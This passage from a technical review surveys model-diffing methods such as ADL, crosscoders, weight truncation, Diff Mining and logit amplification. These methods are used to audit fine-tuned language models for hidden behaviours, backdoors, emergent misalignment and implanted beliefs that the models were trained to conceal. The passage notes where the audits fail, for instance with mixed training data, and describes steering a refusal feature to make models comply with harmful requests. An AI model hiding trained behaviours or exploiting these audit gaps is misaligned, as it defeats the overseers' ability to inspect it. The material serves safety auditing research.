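They then gave the tokens and steered answers to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

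| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more (broad objective) | Grade of 4 or more (specific details) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low standard for safety purposes. For a model trained on harmful medical advice, the agent could earn it by naming medicine as the topic, without noticing that the advice was bad. The gap between 30% and 1% is also less precise than it looks, because the 1% probably represents only about two successes. One per cent of 33 organisms is less than one organism, so the figure presumably counts individual runs, with five per organism. Still, the agent did better with ADL and no prompts than with 50 prompts but no ADL, which is strong evidence that the displacements contain useful information.

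### The part that centring removes

The displacement on prompt i splits into an average and a remainder:

δᵢ = δ̄ + rᵢ

ADL uses the average activation difference, δ̄. If every row comes from the same token position, centring removes δ̄ from CKA, as it removed the planted constant shift. CKA therefore discards the information that let the agent identify the training topic. If a matrix mixes positions with different average displacements, some of the difference remains after centring.

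Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its training loss by making baking-related words more likely, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned activation's component along δ̄ with the base model's and left the rest unchanged. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, the loss fell in Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model but rose slightly in Gemma3 1B.

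As a control, they restored base values along the difference between two random activations, which had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models. This control is weak because the two models differ along δ̄ by construction but may hardly differ along a random direction, so there was less to restore. The fall in loss on ordinary text is better evidence, since merely disturbing a model would usually make its predictions worse.

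### Do narrow model organisms make the task too easy?

If overfitting causes these traces, training on other material as well should weaken them. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 synthetic documents that taught a model false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts made the traces much harder to read. With equal amounts of ordinary and synthetic text, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

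Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B mostly kept the false facts even as their traces faded, so a model can retain an implanted belief after ADL has lost most of its signal. Llama 3.2 1B learned the facts less well from the mixed data, so its weaker trace may partly reflect a weaker change.

The broad fine-tuning that produces chat assistants left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained models they came from, the agent still identified the narrow objective about as well as before, even though the activation differences now included the effects of all the chat training. They conclude that narrow fine-tuning leaves an artificially strong signal and may not represent realistic training well.

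The 91% success rate therefore applies to models trained on a single theme, and a blank ADL result on a broadly trained model is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden in it. Syed's direction for emergent misalignment was also an average displacement on unrelated questions after narrow training, so its 99.6% accuracy may not carry over to models trained on mixed data.

### Learning features from individual displacements

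Averaging also fails when displacements cancel out. In the planted sign flip, for example, δ̄ is zero, so ADL would not detect the change. A sparse autoencoder trained on the individual displacements can assign a separate feature to each direction.

*SAE on activation differences*, a preliminary study, did this for the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using about 18,000 features at layer 13 of 26. From the chat model's reply to an inappropriate prompt, the researchers chose the word "you", where the two models' next-token predictions differed strongly. They picked the feature with the largest estimated effect on that difference. Adding it to the pretrained model made "you" more likely and halved the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions.

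Another feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the pretrained model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers. After "any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" 42% of the time, and steering with the feature cut this to 2%. A distance could have detected both changes but could not have shown that one made a word more likely and the other made a phrase less likely.

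### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models. It encodes a matched pair of activations, x from the base model and y from the fine-tuned one, as a single list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. Two sets of decoder vectors then rebuild the activations:

x ≈ W_base z and y ≈ W_ft z

Each feature has one vector in W_base and one in W_ft. The relative decoder norm is the length of one vector divided by the sum of both lengths. It is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, and close to 0 or 1 for a feature that belongs almost entirely to one model.

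Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tunes because their training rewards accurate reconstruction. Suppose a shared feature is active on 10% of tokens with a strength of 10 in both models. Leaving it out adds 0.1 × 10² × 2 = 20 to the average squared error. Leaving out a new feature that is active on 1% of tokens, with a strength of 3 in the fine-tuned model only, adds 0.01 × 3² = 0.09. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, so the crosscoder uses them for shared structure. CKA underweights small components for a similar reason.

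A crosscoder can miss features that distinguish a chat model from its pretrained version. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that autoencoders trained on the chat model's activations alone, or on the difference between the two models' activations, found many more chat-specific features than a crosscoder did.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the shared dictionary but add a second training objective, which is to predict the displacement itself:

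‖(y − x) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the 80% of features not reserved for shared structure. In the example above, the shared feature has the same vector in both models, so it cancels out of the displacement. All of the error that this term measures now comes from the new feature.

They also chose text that makes the models' differences easier to see. Each model answered 100,000 prompts, and both models then processed all 200,000 prompt-answer pairs. If fine-tuning has changed what a model writes, those answers are more likely than random web text to activate the changed features.

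The test covered ten narrow model organisms. For each one, the researchers took the three unshared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. They counted a success if a feature both changed the model's behaviour and matched what the model had learned.

| Method | Organisms identified, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
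| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| Plain crosscoder, two versions | 4 each |

For one of the plain versions, the paper lists five successes but gives a total of four.

In the models with emergent misalignment, one of the features controlled refusal. Adding it made both the base and fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Training on bad advice had evidently also affected the refusal mechanism, which neither the training topic nor a single distance would have shown.

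Kassem and colleagues' method found a working feature in every organism. They report this as having no false positives, but it measures misses rather than false alarms. They checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model, and relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This was an easy test because displacements between identical models are exactly zero. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder test because it would produce genuine but benign features.

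Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as ADL on false facts and emergent misalignment, and worse on the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats. A language model graded Delta-Crosscoder from five strongly activating texts and two steered answers, while ADL's agent could question the models. Delta-Crosscoder's training included the fine-tuning data by default when these were available, so if the five texts came from those data, they would have revealed the answer. Kassem and colleagues say that leaving the data out did not change the results qualitatively, and an auditor would usually not have them.

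### Keeping the largest change in the weights

The weight difference ΔW can also be split into directions. Singular value decomposition writes it as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the largest singular value σ₁ first. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, keeps only the first term. For an input vector x, the change in the matrix's output is then σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁. The direction is always u₁, and only the amount varies with the input. If fine-tuning concentrated a hidden behaviour in this term, truncation would strip away many of the other changes and make the behaviour easier to find.

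The tests used *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and does not admit to it when asked. Truncation improved substantially on earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed close to the baseline for models trained on example conversations, which Sheshadri and colleagues had already found harder to audit with other tools.

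The largest change in the weights may not be the one that produces the behaviour an auditor cares about. Example conversations also teach tone and format, which could account for the first direction and leave the hidden behaviour in the second or third. Weight directions also did poorly in a related test. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used a singular-value summary of LoRA updates, adapted from *Watch the Weights*, to identify models with backdoors. The summary's average AUC was 0.456, slightly below chance, and adding examples of known backdoors did not help. This does not contradict the AuditBench result, because the task was to classify models rather than describe them.

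### Reading differences in the output

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to either model's internals. It runs both models on the same web texts and subtracts the base model's logit for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts and the first 30 tokens of each.

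Diff Mining is similar to ADL. A model computes its logits by normalising the last layer's activation and multiplying it by an output matrix. If fine-tuning leaves that matrix unchanged, the logit differences are roughly the last-layer displacement converted into token scores. The main difference is that Diff Mining counts tokens in each context's list before averaging across contexts. Suppose a token's logit rises by 5 in a tenth of contexts and falls by 0.6 in the rest. Its average change is −0.04, which is close to zero, but the token may still appear in a tenth of the lists.

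That may help to explain why Diff Mining worked better than ADL when the training data was mixed. It found more relevant tokens and led to better agent scores at every mixture tested, including those with up to twice as much ordinary text as synthetic documents. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on only one family of organisms, copies of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking.

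Another, harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and then to hide them. One pass over web text produced lists containing tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared in 14.9% of the lists and "chocolate" in 12.5%. A token picked at random would appear in about 0.1%.

These tokens are only clues. Nobody could infer from the name "Kotlin" alone that the hidden belief was that reward models penalise a particular feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues already knew all 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. Ordinary words such as "for" and "in" also appeared in nearly 8% of the lists, so a baseline of 0.1% is too low. In other models, mixing in more web text often raised tokens related to pornography, which an auditor might mistake for the purpose of the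 training.

A hidden behaviour may also be too rare to appear when an auditor talks to the model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method, now called logit diff amplification, that exaggerates the difference between the models' logits while generating text. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a harmful token a probability of 1% and the base model gives it 0.1%. Adding the logit difference to the fine-tuned model's logits raises the probability to about 9%. Too much amplification makes the text incoherent. The second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences and did about as well as truncation. If the base model is unavailable, this method can use the fine-tuned model with a safety prompt as the reference.

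### Turning activations into sentences

A list of tokens leaves much for the reader to interpret, and newer methods produce sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped to reveal cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

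The training does not directly reward readable or truthful descriptions, and it gives little weight to small changes. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 3 units is about 0.2% of an activation's squared length, so a description could omit it with almost no penalty. Comparing descriptions of the base and fine-tuned activations might therefore miss a small change that subtraction would isolate. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to describe the weight differences themselves in natural language.

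Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work with results expected within 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved more tractable than a complete explanation, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

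### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Text to process | Result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or similarity score | Activations | Hundreds to thousands of prompts | A number | Does not identify the change |
| ADL | Activations, and the ability to alter them | 10,000 texts, 5 tokens each | Tokens and steered answers | Mixed training data, opposing displacements |
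| Delta-Crosscoder | Same as ADL | About 200 million tokens | Features to read and steer with | Cost, diffuse preferences |
| Weight truncation | Weights | None to compute the truncation | A model with a simplified change | Models trained on example conversations |
| Diff Mining | Logits for the whole vocabulary | 1,000 texts, 30 tokens each | Tokens | Gives topics, not behaviours |

ADL and Diff Mining take little enough compute to run alongside any distance measurement. Delta-Crosscoder processes about 4,000 times as many tokens as ADL's averaging step. Diff Mining needs the least access to the model in principle, but many commercial services return scores for only a few top tokens.

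Unlike a two-sample test, none of these methods comes with a false-alarm rate. An agent told to find out what a model has learned will usually propose something, even for a harmless fine-tune. An auditor could estimate the rate by giving readings from harmless reference models to the same agent and counting how often it reports a dangerous objective.

### Using a distance to decide where to look

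ADL uses the middle layer by default. An auditor who has harmless fine-tunes for comparison could instead measure the length of δ̄ at every layer, divide it by the typical length at that layer in the harmless fine-tunes, and examine the layer with the highest ratio. The division is needed because change usually grows with depth, so the raw length would tend to favour late layers.

Distances are even more useful for choosing which prompts to average. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations of all 1,000 prompts by 1 unit in a harmless direction, and also moves those of ten prompts by 10 units in a harmful direction. The average displacement over all the prompts is 1 unit in the harmless direction and 0.1 in the harmful one, so Patchscope would probably return harmless tokens. If the auditor averages only the ten prompts with the longest displacements, the average is 10 units in the harmful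 direction and still 1 in the harmless one.

*SAE on activation differences* applies the same idea to tokens, choosing which to study by how much the two models' predictions diverge. If the models were run on separate prompts, the MMD witness function could rank the inputs instead, but without pairs there would be no individual displacements to examine.

An auditor can rank only the inputs they already have. When Kocher and colleagues replaced English web text with a multilingual set, Diff Mining found colour words, which matched a hidden belief about answers in Spanish. With school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Neither clue was among the top tokens from the web text.
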